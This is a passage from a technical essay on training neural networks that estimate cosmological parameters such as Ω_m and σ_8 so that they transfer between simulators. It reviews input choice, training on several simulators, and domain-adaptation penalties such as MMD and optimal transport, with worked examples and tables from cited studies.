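De Santi and colleagues then trained further networks on Astrid with different inputs.

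| Inputs | Error on Astrid | Error on the other sets | Chi-squared on the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions and velocity | 0.043 | 0.015 to 0.047 | 0.2 to 2.4 |
| Positions, velocity and stellar mass | 0.039 | 0.032 to 0.077 | 2.8 to 14.2 |
| Positions only | 0.084 or more | up to 2.230 | up to 71 |
| Velocity only | 0.082 or less | up to 0.082 | up to 8.9 |

Stellar mass improved the predictions on Astrid but worsened them on most other sets. It therefore behaves like a shortcut, as expected, because it depends so strongly on feedback. Leaving it out raises the error on Astrid by only about 0.004. The true increase may be slightly larger, since de Santi and colleagues excluded an outlier only for the network without stellar mass.

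Adding stellar mass improved some scores on Magneticum. De Santi and colleagues point out that anyone with only Astrid and Magneticum would have concluded that the larger set of inputs was more accurate and more robust.

With positions alone, the largest error was 2.230, more than five times the whole range of Ω_m, but the halo network transferred well using only positions. This is probably partly because gravity determines where the halos are, while the recipe strongly affects which of them contain a galaxy heavy enough to enter the catalogue. Whether positions are a safe input can therefore depend on the type of object.

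Velocities alone also gave poor predictions, with an R² of at most 0.36. The network that used only velocities processed each galaxy separately and then pooled the results, so it had no information about which galaxies were neighbours. Neither input is enough on its own, so the successful network must be combining them.

Avoiding recipe-dependent inputs left no usable estimate of σ_8. De Santi and colleagues tried several sets of inputs, and none gave a robust network. Two of these networks, one with the galaxies' stellar masses and one with the masses of their halos, had errors above 0.1 and a negative R² even on Astrid. The researchers suggest using larger simulated volumes or galaxies at earlier epochs.

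### Is it the physics or the variety of the training data?

De Santi and colleagues suspect that their network found a physical relation that doesn't depend on how galaxies form. Gravity pulls matter towards dense regions, and the continuity equation, which says that matter is neither created nor destroyed, links this flow to the growth of those regions. How fast they grow depends on Ω_m. The network would need galaxy positions to locate the dense regions and velocities to tell how fast the galaxies are moving, and the experiments showed that it does need both. Simulations use the same law of gravity whatever their recipe for galaxy formation, which would explain why the network transfers between them.

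Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023), in *A universal equation to predict Ω_m from halo and galaxy catalogues*, looked for such a relation directly. They first trained a much smaller network on Gadget halos, with an error of about 6%, and then used symbolic regression to replace each of its parts with a formula. They edited the formulas so that the speeds of two neighbouring halos enter the pair calculation only through their difference, which also improved the accuracy. The resulting equation works in steps:

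1. Rescale each halo's speed to v = (speed − 189 km/s)/δ, with δ = 129 km/s.
2. For each pair of halos within about 6.5 million light-years of each other, calculate two numbers from the difference in v, the distance and an angle.
3. Add these numbers up over each halo's neighbours and combine the sums with the halo's own v.
4. Add the results up over all halos and convert the totals into Ω_m.

The equation had an error of 6.7% on new Gadget halos, and it remained accurate on halos from the other gravity codes and from simulations with gas. This is good evidence that, for halos, the relation depends little on the code or the recipe.

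The evidence is weaker for galaxies. The small network failed on galaxies from all six sets that Shao and colleagues tried. The equation also failed with δ = 129 km/s, and it worked only after they adjusted δ separately for each set. They suggest the adjustment may account for the complicated relation between galaxies and halos. But nobody can then fit δ to real data, which is also the drawback of k in the formula for single galaxies. They also removed catalogues whose density of galaxies was outside the range of the training halos, including a large fraction of those from Astrid and IllustrisTNG.

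The competing explanation is that Astrid happens to be a good training set. Its catalogues contain between about 30 and 5,000 galaxies each, a much wider range than in IllustrisTNG or SIMBA. A network trained on Astrid therefore rarely has to extrapolate to galaxy counts outside its training range. Such extrapolation was the main source of the errors in Ω_m in the CROCODILE test.

De Santi and colleagues also trained networks on IllustrisTNG and SIMBA with the same inputs, but these did not transfer. Their errors were about 0.03 on their own suites, lower than the Astrid network's error on Astrid, but reached 0.190 on other suites, which is worse than always answering 0.30. Chi-squared reached 682. The worst results were on Magneticum, whose catalogues contain between 1,000 and 5,500 galaxies. When de Santi and colleagues reduced the number of Magneticum galaxies by raising the minimum stellar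 mass, the networks did about as well there as on the other unfamiliar suites. This is strong evidence of a range mismatch, because only the test catalogues changed.

Varying more parameters did not solve the problem either. A network trained on the IllustrisTNG set with 28 varied parameters predicted poorly on the other simulations. Galaxy numbers in that set vary more than in the ordinary IllustrisTNG set, but less than in Astrid.

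### Training on a cheaper kind of simulation

If variety matters, a simulator that needs little computing and produces many different galaxy populations might provide a better training set than one that needs a lot. Semi-analytic models are simulators of this kind. They start from a finished gravity-only simulation, follow how its halos grow and merge, and use simple equations to calculate how much gas each halo holds, how many stars form and what the black holes do. This takes far less computing than simulating the gas.

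De Santi, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Galaxy Phase-Space and Field-Level Cosmology*, trained a network on 850 simulations made with one such model, L-Galaxies, using the same inputs and graph design as in 2023. They varied 14 of its astrophysical parameters, some over many powers of ten, and the catalogues contained from one to 19,308 galaxies. The network's mean relative error was 8.6% on new L-Galaxies catalogues. With no predictions excluded, it stayed below 12% on three other semi-analytic models and on Astrid, SIMBA, IllustrisTNG and SWIFT-EAGLE. It rose to 14% on the IllustrisTNG set with 28 parameters and to 28% on Magneticum.

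A network trained on GAEA, another semi-analytic model, struggled on other simulations. GAEA and L-Galaxies used the same gravity simulations and the same programs for finding halos and tracing their mergers, and the networks took the same inputs, so the difference must come from the recipes and how widely their parameters varied. De Santi and colleagues varied only four parameters in GAEA, and its galaxy numbers cover a narrower range than those in L-Galaxies. They attribute the failure to this, but add that other galaxy properties may also vary more in L-Galaxies and that nobody has yet compared them directly.

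The result on Magneticum suggests that the range of galaxy numbers is only part of the explanation. Magneticum's numbers lie well inside the range of L-Galaxies, yet the error on Magneticum was more than three times the error on L-Galaxies. Leaving out the 8% of catalogues with the worst predictions changed the scores little. Magneticum must therefore arrange or move its galaxies differently from L-Galaxies.

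The two explanations are compatible, and the experiments support both. The network trained on Astrid failed to transfer when the velocities were removed, and networks trained on IllustrisTNG or SIMBA failed to transfer even with the velocities included. In these tests, the network needed both suitable inputs and training data that covered a wide enough range of them.

### Practical rules

These results suggest several rules for choosing inputs:

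1. Start with quantities that depend mainly on the physics all the simulators share, and check that each simulator defines them in the same way. Stellar mass, for example, comes from an equation in a semi-analytic model but from adding up star particles in a simulation with gas. The program that identifies the objects matters too. The halo network of 2022 failed on halos that a different program had found in the simulations, although the smaller network behind the equation passed the same test.

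2. Look for ways in which an input could reveal the label through the set-up of the simulation, as the minimum halo mass does. A test on other simulators may not expose such a leak if they all share the set-up.

3. Add uncertain inputs one at a time, retrain, and score each network on the training simulator and on several others. A single test simulator may happen to resemble the training simulator in just the property one has added, as Magneticum may resemble Astrid in stellar mass.

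4. Vary arbitrary selection thresholds during training, and compare the range of every input, including the number of objects, with its range in the test data. Where the test data lie outside, a wider training set may help more than a further reduction of the inputs.

5. List what the simulators have in common that a real survey lacks. CAMELS boxes are periodic, so a galaxy near one face counts as a neighbour of those near the opposite face. When de Santi and colleagues removed the links across the faces, the Astrid network's estimates shifted noticeably, even for Astrid galaxies. They retrained it without those links and tested it on 100 cubes cut from a much larger IllustrisTNG simulation. The error was 0.089 and chi-squared was 34, although 35 very poor predictions accounted for much of this.

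6. Keep one simulator out of all these comparisons and use it only for the final test.

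## Training on several simulators at once

To choose safe inputs, someone has to work out which ones depend on the simulator's recipe. Training on several simulators at once automates part of that work. If a pattern relates to the label differently in simulators A and B, a network that relies on it makes errors on at least one of them, and training on both penalises those errors.

### How a mix changes the best predictor

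In the worked example with two inputs, x2 is t plus noise in A and half of t plus noise in B. Suppose that half the training examples come from each simulator and that the predictor is again a single weighted sum of the inputs. Across the mix, x2 is 0.75·t on average, and the deviation of 0.25·t in either direction acts as extra noise. It raises the noise variance of x2 from 0.01 to 0.0725. The precision of x2 as a measurement of t, which was 100 in A and 25 in B, falls to 0.75²/0.0725 = 7.8, below the 10 of x1. The best predictor becomes

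f(x) = 0.533·x1 + 0.551·x2.

The table gives its mean squared error on A, B, and two simulators that were not in the training mix, one with c = 0.75 and one with c = 0.25.

| Predictor | A (c = 1) | B (c = 0.5) | c = 0.75 | c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 0.009 | 0.220 | 0.064 | 0.478 |
| Trained on B | 0.471 | 0.028 | 0.129 | 0.168 |
| Trained on A and B | 0.039 | 0.068 | 0.034 | 0.140 |
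| Using x1 alone | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

The mixed predictor is worse on A than the predictor trained on A, and worse on B than the one trained on B, but it beats both of them on the two new simulators. When c is between about 0.40 and 1.29, a somewhat wider range than the mix covers, it also beats the predictor that ignores x2. Outside that range, as at c = 0.25, it does worse than that predictor because it still gives x2 some weight.

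A neural network is not limited to one weighted sum, and this weakens the argument. Such a network approaches the average label for each input, which for an equal mix is

m(x) = p(A | x)·m_A(x) + p(B | x)·m_B(x),

where p(A | x) is the probability that an example with input x came from A. If the input reveals its source, one of the probabilities is close to 1 and the other close to 0. The network can then behave like two specialists with a switch between them, and it has no need for patterns that the simulators share. A map with thousands of pixels may well give away which program made it. Low errors on every simulator in the mix are therefore compatible with both kinds of network, and only a simulator outside the mix can tell them apart.

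Mixing also does not correct a flaw that all the simulators share. If c were 1 in every simulator in the mix, x2 would keep its full weight of 0.901, regardless of how x2 relates to t in the real universe. Testing on a held-out simulator would not reveal the problem if c were 1 there too.

Something like this may have happened with maps of total matter. Ni and colleagues tested a network trained on IllustrisTNG that estimated both Ω_m and σ_8 correctly on SIMBA. On Astrid, it still estimated Ω_m correctly but got σ_8 wrong, and on Magneticum its σ_8 was biased in a similar way. They speculate that the network relied on some complex feature, possibly a numerical one, that IllustrisTNG and SIMBA happen to share. Adding SIMBA maps to the training set would have done little to stop the network from relying on such a feature, since it already worked on SIMBA. Looking at the maps would not have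 revealed the problem either, because those from IllustrisTNG and Astrid resemble each other more than either resembles SIMBA's.

### From two reionization simulators to four

*Understanding the Impact of Semi-numeric Reionization Models when using CNNs* (Zhou and La Plante, 2021) describes an early test of mixing, with only two simulators. The test used 1,000 sets of images made with 21cmFAST and 1,000 made with zreion. Networks were trained to predict the optical depth, which measures how much of the light left over from the Big Bang scattered off electrons that reionization had freed. A network trained on one simulator was within 5% of the true value on images from that simulator, but its errors on images from the other ranged from a few per cent to over 20%. A network trained on an equal mix stayed within 5% on both.

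The researchers had no third simulator, so they could not tell whether the mixed network had found shared patterns or had learned to identify the simulator and apply separate rules to each. They suspected the latter. They calculated how strongly each pixel affected the prediction, and the patterns differed between 21cmFAST and zreion images, so the network was still treating the two differently. Their images also came from a single initial density field, so a network could learn particular places in the simulated volume. *Reproducibility of machine learning analyses of 21 cm reionization maps* (2024) recommends testing on newly simulated volumes instead, because no training set is certain to contain the density field of the real universe.

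Solt and colleagues supplied both missing pieces in 2026. They used four datasets and gave every simulated history its own density field.

| Dataset | Program | Ionising efficiency ζ | How it decides what is ionised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV | 21cmFAST | Depends on halo mass | Marks the centre of each sphere that passes the test |
| FS | 21cmFAST | Depends on halo mass | Marks the whole sphere |
| MI | 21cmFAST | Same for all halos | Marks the centre |
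| ZR | zreion | Not used | Derives the time of ionisation from the density |

Each example is a data cube of 30 images, each 256 pixels wide, of the radio signal from neutral hydrogen. The images run from redshift 14.7 to 6. Redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched the light, so a higher value means an earlier time. The label is the duration of reionization, measured in redshift. The images contain no noise or interference from other radio sources, which makes the task easier than it would be with real observations.

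Every network had the same design and trained on 2,400 cubes in total. Networks trained on two simulators received 1,200 cubes from each, and those trained on three received 800 from each, so more data could not explain any improvement. The researchers tested each network on 280 cubes per simulator and repeated the experiment with eight different divisions of the data (folds). The table shows the average mean squared errors.

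| Simulators in training | Pairings of a training set with an unseen simulator | Error on unseen simulators | Error on simulators in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Training on three simulators instead of one cut the squared error on unseen simulators by about 60%. The typical error in redshift fell from 0.57 to 0.36, which is still more than three times the 0.10 error of a network tested on the single simulator it was trained on. On the simulators used for training, the typical error rose from 0.10 to 0.17. Part of that increase may come from conflicting patterns and part from having only a third as many cubes from each simulator, but this experiment can't separate the two effects.

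### Diversity or similarity

Solt and colleagues attribute the improvement to diversity, which averages out the misleading features of individual simulators. Another explanation is possible, because two of their datasets, CV and FS, are very similar. Both use the same program and the same treatment of ζ, and they differ only in how they mark ionised bubbles and, slightly, in their parameter ranges. A network trained on CV alone has an error of 0.02 on FS, and transfer from FS to CV also works well.

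The more simulators a training set contains, the more likely it is to include one that closely resembles the test simulator. When FS is the unseen simulator, CV, which closely resembles it, is in one of the three one-simulator training sets, two of the three two-simulator sets, and the only three-simulator set. The average error on FS would therefore fall as training sets grew, even if adding other simulators to CV did not reduce it.

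For FS, adding them did achieve nothing, or worse:

| Training set | Error on FS |
|---|---|
| CV | 0.02 |
| CV and ZR | 0.02 |
| CV and MI | 0.03 |
| CV, MI and ZR | 0.06 |

The most diverse training set has the highest error. If the target had been known in advance to be FS, the best choice would have been to train on CV, either alone or with ZR.

Near-twins alone could account for roughly three-fifths of the reported fall in average error, from 0.32 with one training simulator to 0.13 with three. With one training simulator, two of the 12 pairings are CV with FS. If both have an error of 0.02, the other ten must average 0.38 to give the reported 0.32. If adding simulators had helped only by bringing in near-twins, the average would have been about 0.26 with two simulators and 0.20 with three.

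The rest of the improvement looks real. Assuming that networks transfer to CV as well as they do to FS, the average error in pairings without a near-twin falls from 0.38 with one training simulator to about 0.24 with two and 0.20 with three. The average for three comes from only two pairings, in which the unseen simulators are MI and ZR. The averages for one and two also include tests on CV and FS, so the three averages don't cover quite the same tasks.

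The clearest single gain from diversity was in the test on MI. A network trained on FS had an error of 0.28 on MI, and replacing half its FS cubes with ZR cubes lowered the error to 0.20. The standard error over the folds was 0.01 for both. ZR is the dataset least like the others, so the improvement is unlikely to come from a close resemblance between ZR and MI.

Some of that gain could arise because adding another dataset can widen the range of durations in the training data. Networks trained on CV, FS or ZR alone never predicted a duration shorter than the shortest they were trained on. Solt and colleagues adjusted the simulators' parameters to make the durations overlap, so this should have affected few test cubes. They also looked for direct evidence of averaging out by mapping which parts of the images most affected the predictions of networks trained on one simulator and on three. The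 maps differed, but showed no consistent trend that would explain the improvement.

### The crudest simulator

It is unclear from these results whether training should include a crude simulator. zreion is the more approximate of the two programs and treats each cell as either fully ionised or fully neutral. Adding it helped FS-trained networks on MI and made no difference to CV-trained networks on FS. In the worst case, adding it to CV and MI doubled the error on FS from 0.03 to 0.06. The smaller number of CV cubes probably didn't cause this, since halving that number to make room for zreion cubes had left the error at 0.02.

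When ZR was the unseen simulator, adding training simulators brought no significant improvement. This result matters more than the averages suggest, because the network with three training datasets was trained on three versions of 21cmFAST and then tested on a program built on a different principle. Solt and colleagues think the added simulators may not have helped because ZR is so unlike the others and the least grounded in physics. If so, adding simulators works best when the unseen simulator resembles those used in training.

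The four datasets are also less independent than they appear, because they all use density fields from 21cmFAST. This includes ZR, since zreion cannot generate density fields that evolve over time. A mistake in those fields would affect all four datasets, so no test among them could reveal it.

### More parameters or another recipe

Varying the parameters of one recipe could, in principle, work as well as adding a second recipe. If A's parameters can move c anywhere between 0.5 and 1, a wide sample of A serves the same purpose as a mix of A and B. If no setting of A brings c near 0.5, covering those values requires another recipe.

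Ni and colleagues compared the ordinary IllustrisTNG set, which varies six parameters, with an extended set that varies 28. The 22 additional parameters only modestly increased the spread in how strongly gas clumps, even though some of them have effects as large as the original six. The researchers explain that when many parameters vary independently, their effects tend to cancel. If all 28 had equal and independent effects, the typical spread would grow by a factor of √(28/6), or about 2.2, while the most extreme combination would be 4.7 times as far from the average. The parameter ranges allow such extreme combinations, but a random sample of about a thousand simulations rarely comes near them.

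Astrid's ordinary six-parameter set varies more in this respect than the 28-parameter set. On small scales, the strength of its gas clumping spans a factor of about 100 and covers the whole range of both IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. In some Astrid simulations, matter clumps more strongly than it would under gravity alone, which never happens in the IllustrisTNG and SIMBA sets used for comparison. However, the 28-parameter set has a wider range of black-hole masses and of heavy elements in stars, because several of its added parameters act directly on them. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much a network's inputs will vary.

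Widening the training data has had mixed results. The 28-parameter set failed as a training set for galaxy catalogues, and the network that failed on CROCODILE was trained on a suite that varies 35 parameters of the IllustrisTNG model. But a network trained on L-Galaxies, with 14 parameters varied over very wide ranges, transferred to several simulators.

*Inferring IGM parameters from the redshifted 21-cm Power Spectrum* (2024), a reionization study, reports the same limit for a network trained on the simulator GRIZZLY. The training set also included power spectra shaped like those of another program, C2RAY, but it was still not enough for data from simulators that work very differently. The study found no close match in the training set for the 21cmFAST test data, which is a range mismatch.

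*Continuous Representations of Baryonic Feedback for Robust Inference from Multiple Simulation Suites* tries to avoid the choice. It treats the CAMELS suites as samples from one continuous space of feedback physics, which a network learns from maps of stars and gas. An analysis can then average over that space, including the gaps between existing recipes. How much this helps depends on whether reality lies among the recipes or far beyond them, as with c = 0.75 and c = 0.25 in the example.

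None of these studies compared a wider single recipe with a mix of recipes using the same number of simulations, so they don't show directly which works better.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The evidence supports generating part of the training set with a second simulator. In the reionization study, networks trained on 1,200 cubes from each of two simulators did better, on average, on unseen simulators than networks trained on 2,400 cubes from one. After my rough correction for very similar simulators, most of the improvement from adding a second simulator remains (0.38 to 0.24), but the improvement from adding a third is small (0.24 to 0.20).

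This evidence comes from one kind of data and four related datasets, and nobody has repeated the experiment with galaxy catalogues.

The comparison of Astrid with the 28-parameter set also supports checking how much the inputs vary rather than counting parameters. A pilot of a few dozen runs from each recipe is enough to show whether the input ranges overlap and which parameters widen them.

The remaining advice is a matter of judgement. Suppose a group can run 1,000 simulations and has four recipes, two of them nearly identical. A reasonable plan is to keep one recipe out of training and use 100 runs of it for the final test. If that recipe is one of the similar pair, the other should stay out of training too. If both of the pair are in training, they should together get as many runs as the third recipe, because giving all three equal numbers would mean that two-thirds of the training data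 came from what is almost a single recipe.

Giving equal portions of the training data to recipes that really differ is a sensible default, but no experiment has shown that it is best. A crude simulator can be given a small portion on trial. To decide whether to keep it, the group should leave out each training recipe in turn and score the network on the missing one, which keeps the 100 reserved runs out of the decision. Engineers who train a robot's controller in several physics engines face the same choices.

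Simulations that need less computing may stretch the budget further. *FastPM* (2026) reports that a CAMELS run with gas takes twelve times as much computing as one with gravity alone. That paper trains a network first on fast, approximate gravity simulations and then on a smaller number of runs with gas. The computing saved could go toward runs of another recipe. But all the study's runs with gas come from IllustrisTNG, so whether such a network transfers better between recipes is still untested.

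## Training a network to ignore which simulator the data came from

A network trained on data from several simulators can still learn a separate rule for each one. Domain adaptation discourages this by adding a penalty that grows with the difference between the network's features for one simulator's data and its features for another's. Features are the numbers that the network's inner layers calculate from the input.

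### The loss

It helps to split the network in two. An encoder turns the input x into features z, and a regressor turns z into the prediction. Training then minimises

loss = prediction error + λ · D(z_A, z_B),

where D measures how much the distribution of features from simulator A differs from that of simulator B, and the constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. As λ grows, the network gives up accuracy on A in exchange for features that look alike.

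Unlike the prediction error, D doesn't require labels. It needs only inputs from both simulators and a record of which simulator each one came from. Researchers can therefore adapt a network to a simulator whose labels they lack, or to telescope data, which have none. However, a second simulator used this way no longer counts as held-out.

In the worked example with two inputs, the penalty makes the network drop the shortcut without using any labels from B. Suppose that the network has a single feature, a weighted sum of x1 and x2, and that λ is large enough to force the feature's distribution to match exactly between A and B. Apart from changes of scale, the only two sums that match are x1 alone and x2 − 0.75·x1. The second equals 0.25·t on average in A and −0.25·t in B. Training settles on x1 because its prediction error on A is 0.091, compared with 0.515 for the second sum.

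### Measuring the difference between features

The most common formula for D is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two feature values, such as

k(u, v) = exp[−(u − v)²/(2h²)],

which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 once they are several widths h apart. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B.

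If the two sets of features have the same distribution, examples from different simulators are on average as similar as examples from the same one, and the result is zero.

If h = 1 and two examples from simulator A have features 0 and 1 while two from B have features 2 and 3, the average similarity is 0.80 within each set, counting each example's similarity to itself, and 0.22 between the sets. MMD² is then 1.16. If training shifts B's features to 0.5 and 1.5, MMD² falls to 0.12, and if it shifts them to 0 and 1, MMD² is zero. The calculation doesn't use the labels, so MMD² would still be zero if the example at 0 had the low label in A and the high label in B.

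Adversarial alignment replaces the formula with a second network. Researchers train this classifier to identify the simulator from the features, while training the encoder to make the classifier fail. If the classifier gives probability p to the correct simulator, its loss is −ln p, averaged over the examples. When two simulators are equally common and the features contain no information about the source, the lowest average loss the classifier can achieve is 0.69, at p = 0.5. The encoder's loss includes the classifier's loss with a minus sign, so it falls as the simulators become harder to tell apart. Gradient reversal trains both networks in one step by flipping the sign of the classifier's corrections before they reach the encoder.

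MMD and adversarial training both need careful tuning. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025) describe the kernel as the most important setting for MMD in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* They warn that adversarial training can be unstable and adds more settings to tune, including the design of the classifier.

### A galaxy graph adapted between two suites

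In *Domain Adaptive Graph Neural Networks for Constraining Cosmological Parameters* (2023), Roncoli, Voetberg and colleagues applied MMD to the galaxy graphs on which transfer had failed in 2022. They kept the design of Villanueva-Domingo and Villaescusa-Navarro's network and all its inputs, including the galaxy properties that had widened the gap between the errors on the two suites. Each suite supplied 1,000 simulations, with 700 used for training and 150 for the final test. The graphs from one suite were labelled and those from the other were not. A weight of about λ = 0.1 worked best.

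| Direction | Chi-squared without adaptation | Chi-squared with MMD |
|---|---|---|
| IllustrisTNG to SIMBA | 59 | 18 |
| SIMBA to IllustrisTNG | 186 | 20 |

The relative error in Ω_m on the other suite fell by up to 28%, while accuracy on the training suite stayed comparable. Two-dimensional projections of the features suggest why. Without the penalty, graphs from the two suites could lie close together despite very different values of Ω_m, and a regressor can't predict very different values from nearly identical features. With the penalty, the features from the two suites overlapped, and Ω_m increased in the same direction in both.

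Even after adaptation, a chi-squared of 18 to 20 means that errors are more than four times the stated uncertainty. If the unadapted error was a little over 20%, as in the 2022 study, reducing it by 28% would leave about 15%, at least three times the error within a suite. De Santi and colleagues' Astrid network had transferred far better without any adaptation, which makes it hard to accept Roncoli and colleagues' conclusion that robustness across cosmological datasets requires domain adaptation.

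The 2026 review *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* considers galaxy graphs good candidates for adaptation because they need only small modifications, which it calls a necessary condition for success. On that view, adaptation works best when added to well-chosen inputs. The 2023 experiment did not test that combination.

### Hydrogen maps from unseen suites

The 2023 network had already processed data from the suite it was tested on. *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models IllustrisTNG, SIMBA, Astrid, and Eagle* (Jo, Genel and colleagues, 2025) addresses a harder task, domain generalization, in which the network trains on no data from the test suites, not even unlabelled data. Its Model-Insensitive Estimator (MIEST) learned to estimate Ω_m and σ_8 from labelled neutral hydrogen maps from IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, and was then tested on Astrid and SWIFT-EAGLE.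 Each suite has 15,000 maps, 15 from each simulation.

MIEST's loss has four terms:

loss = J₁ + J₂ − β·H + γ·I.

J₁ and J₂ train the estimate and its stated uncertainty. H is the loss of a classifier that identifies the suite from the features, so the minus sign favours features that make the suite harder to identify. I measures how much information the features retain about the map, and penalising it compresses the features. Training alternates between updating everything except the classifier and updating only the classifier.

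As intended, the penalties made the features of the two training suites hard to tell apart. The AUC for separating them was 0.97 in the best network without the penalties and 0.53, barely better than guessing, with them. The penalties also reduced accuracy on the training suites, much more for σ_8 than for Ω_m. In IllustrisTNG, the relative error rose from 4.2 to 7.4% for σ_8 and from 4.3 to 4.5% for Ω_m.

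Jo and colleagues report that the penalties reduced the errors on the two unseen suites by an average of 17% for Ω_m and 38% for σ_8. Those figures compare one selected network trained with the penalties to one trained without them. Across the many networks they trained each way, the average improvement was smaller. The table gives the relative errors, with the standard deviation between trainings.

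| Label and unseen suite | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Ω_m, Astrid | 15.7 ± 2.8% | 14.1 ± 2.6% |
| Ω_m, SWIFT-EAGLE | 16.9 ± 2.0% | 17.9 ± 2.4% |
| σ_8, Astrid | 14.5 ± 1.9% | 12.8 ± 0.5% |
| σ_8, SWIFT-EAGLE | 12.7 ± 1.0% | 11.8 ± 1.0% |

Averaged over the two suites, the improvement from the penalties is about 2% for Ω_m and 10% for σ_8. Even with the penalties, the errors for σ_8 are hardly below the 13% from always answering 0.80. The penalties remove most of the bias in σ_8, which falls from around 0.1 to 0.02, but a constant answer would have no bias either. The selected network does better than a constant answer, with errors of about 11% on Astrid and 9% on SWIFT-EAGLE, so some information about σ_8 seems to carry over. For Ω_m, the networks do far better than a constant answer, but they do nearly as well without the penalties.

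The networks without penalties also trained on both suites, so the comparison measures what alignment adds to simple mixing. It doesn't separate the classifier's contribution from that of compression. Jo and colleagues strengthened the two penalties together, raising both β and γ. The error on the training suites rose steadily, while the error on the unseen suites fell and then rose, turning at weaker penalties for Ω_m than for σ_8. Finding the turning point for a new simulator would require labels from that simulator.

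### Matching robot demonstrations with optimal transport

MMD compares two whole clouds of features, without asking which example in one corresponds to which in the other. Optimal transport makes this correspondence explicit. It treats each example as a small quantity of material and looks for the cheapest way to move A's material onto B's:

cost = minimum over Π of Σ Π_ij · C_ij,

where Π_ij is the amount moved from example i in A to example j in B, and C_ij is the cost per unit. In the standard version, all of A's material has to move and all of B's places have to be filled.

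Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training*, used this method for robot arms that learn by copying demonstrations. The input is a camera image and the label is the action to take. They pair source and target images by minimizing the distance between the images' features plus the distance between the arm's poses. Suppose a left pose has feature 0 and a right pose has feature 1 in the source simulation, while in the target simulation the left pose has 0.9 and the right pose 0.1. With squared distances, matching by features alone pairs left with right, for a total of 0.02. If the poses are 2 units apart, including them raises the total for that pairing to 8.02, while the correct pairing has a total of 1.62. Training then moves the features of correctly paired images closer together.

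The poses act as labels, so this method requires some labelled demonstrations from the target. In the tests between simulations, Cheng and colleagues had up to 1,000 demonstrations from the source but only ten from the target. They therefore used unbalanced optimal transport, which penalises unmatched samples instead of requiring every sample to be matched, and chose training batches from demonstrations with similar movements.

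Both simulated domains used the Robosuite framework. The target differed from the source in camera angle or surface texture, but not in contact physics. The table shows the success rate, averaged over three tasks and both kinds of change.

| Training method | Starting positions covered by target demonstrations | Other starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0 | 0 |
| Target only | 0.48 | 0 |
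| MMD | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Simple mixing | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Optimal transport | 0.78 | 0.36 |

Most of the gain over target-only training came from simple mixing. Optimal transport beat mixing in four of the six cases. Most success rates are multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 attempts per case. If so, the difference of 0.07 between the two methods' averages is about two standard errors, before allowing for chance differences between training runs. The methods ranked in the same order when the policies used three-dimensional point clouds instead of images, with 0.46 for MMD, 0.62 for mixing and 0.68 for optimal transport.

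The averages for the other starting positions combine very different results. With optimal transport, the robot succeeded in 63% of attempts after a change of texture but in only 11% after a change of camera angle. No method taught the robot to handle a moved camera in places without target demonstrations.

### When matched features give wrong predictions

Alignment can do harm even if the two simulators follow identical recipes. Suppose a network sorts galaxies into merging and not merging, and each kind looks the same in A and B, but half of A's galaxies are merging and only 10% of B's are. A network trained without the alignment penalty could classify every galaxy correctly in both. If the penalty forces the features to have exactly the same distribution, the network must classify the same share of galaxies as merging in each simulator. If it is right about every galaxy in A, that share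 is 50%, so at least 40% of its answers in B are wrong.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a general form of this result. When the label distributions differ, a network with perfectly matched features and zero error on the training data must have some minimum error on the other data, whatever algorithm produced the features.

The same mismatch can make the penalty favour a shortcut. In the worked example, if the labels in B are twice as widely spread as in A, x2 has the same distribution in both simulators, because it is half of t in B, but x1 does not. Strict alignment therefore selects x2 alone. The resulting predictor has an error of 0.01 on A and 1.03 on B. Ordinary training on A would have given an error on B of 0.85 with both inputs and 0.12 with x1 alone.

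Elsemüller and colleagues found this pattern in their tests of both MMD and adversarial alignment. Alignment helped when the new data contained noise that the simulator left out, but it could fail when the true parameter values followed a different distribution than in training. They explain that the penalty makes the network ignore whatever in the data conflicts with the simulator, including evidence that the parameter lies outside the expected range. An earlier study had found MMD robust to such shifts, but it tested only one observed dataset, and Elsemüller and colleagues could not replicate its conclusion.

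The CAMELS suites avoid this problem because they cover the same range of Ω_m evenly. It can still occur when the recipe influences the label, as with the duration of reionization. It also occurs with observations, because every part of the sky has the same Ω_m. The same problem may explain why MMD did poorly on the robot tasks. The source demonstrations covered all the starting positions and the target demonstrations covered only some, so forcing the two distributions to match would pair positions that don't correspond. Cheng and colleagues chose the unbalanced form of optimal transport to avoid this.

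Equal label distributions still don't guarantee that a classifier trained on A will work on B if the relation between input and label has changed. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed a simple example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. A's inputs lie evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 belong to class 1. B's lie evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 belong to class 1. Half of each set is in class 1, and a rule that assigns class 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect on both. If the encoder adds 1 to A's inputs and subtracts 1 from B's, both sets of features lie evenly between 0 and 1, and any measure of the difference between them is zero. But class 1 is now the upper half of A's features and the lower half of B's. Any answer a classifier gives for a feature value is therefore right in one simulator and wrong in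 the other, so its two error rates add up to 1, and a network that is perfect on A gets everything in B wrong.

According to a theorem that Zhao and colleagues discuss, the error on B is at most the sum of three terms, leaving aside the effect of finite samples: the error on A, a measure of the difference between the two simulators' features, and the lowest combined error that any single rule could reach on both simulators with those features. Alignment reduces the first two terms, but in the example it raises the third from 0 to 1. Measuring the third term requires labels from B. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes an unobservable error that alignment can introduce, and argues that successful adaptation often depends entirely on assumptions about unobservable quantities. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) treats the second and third terms as a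 trade-off.

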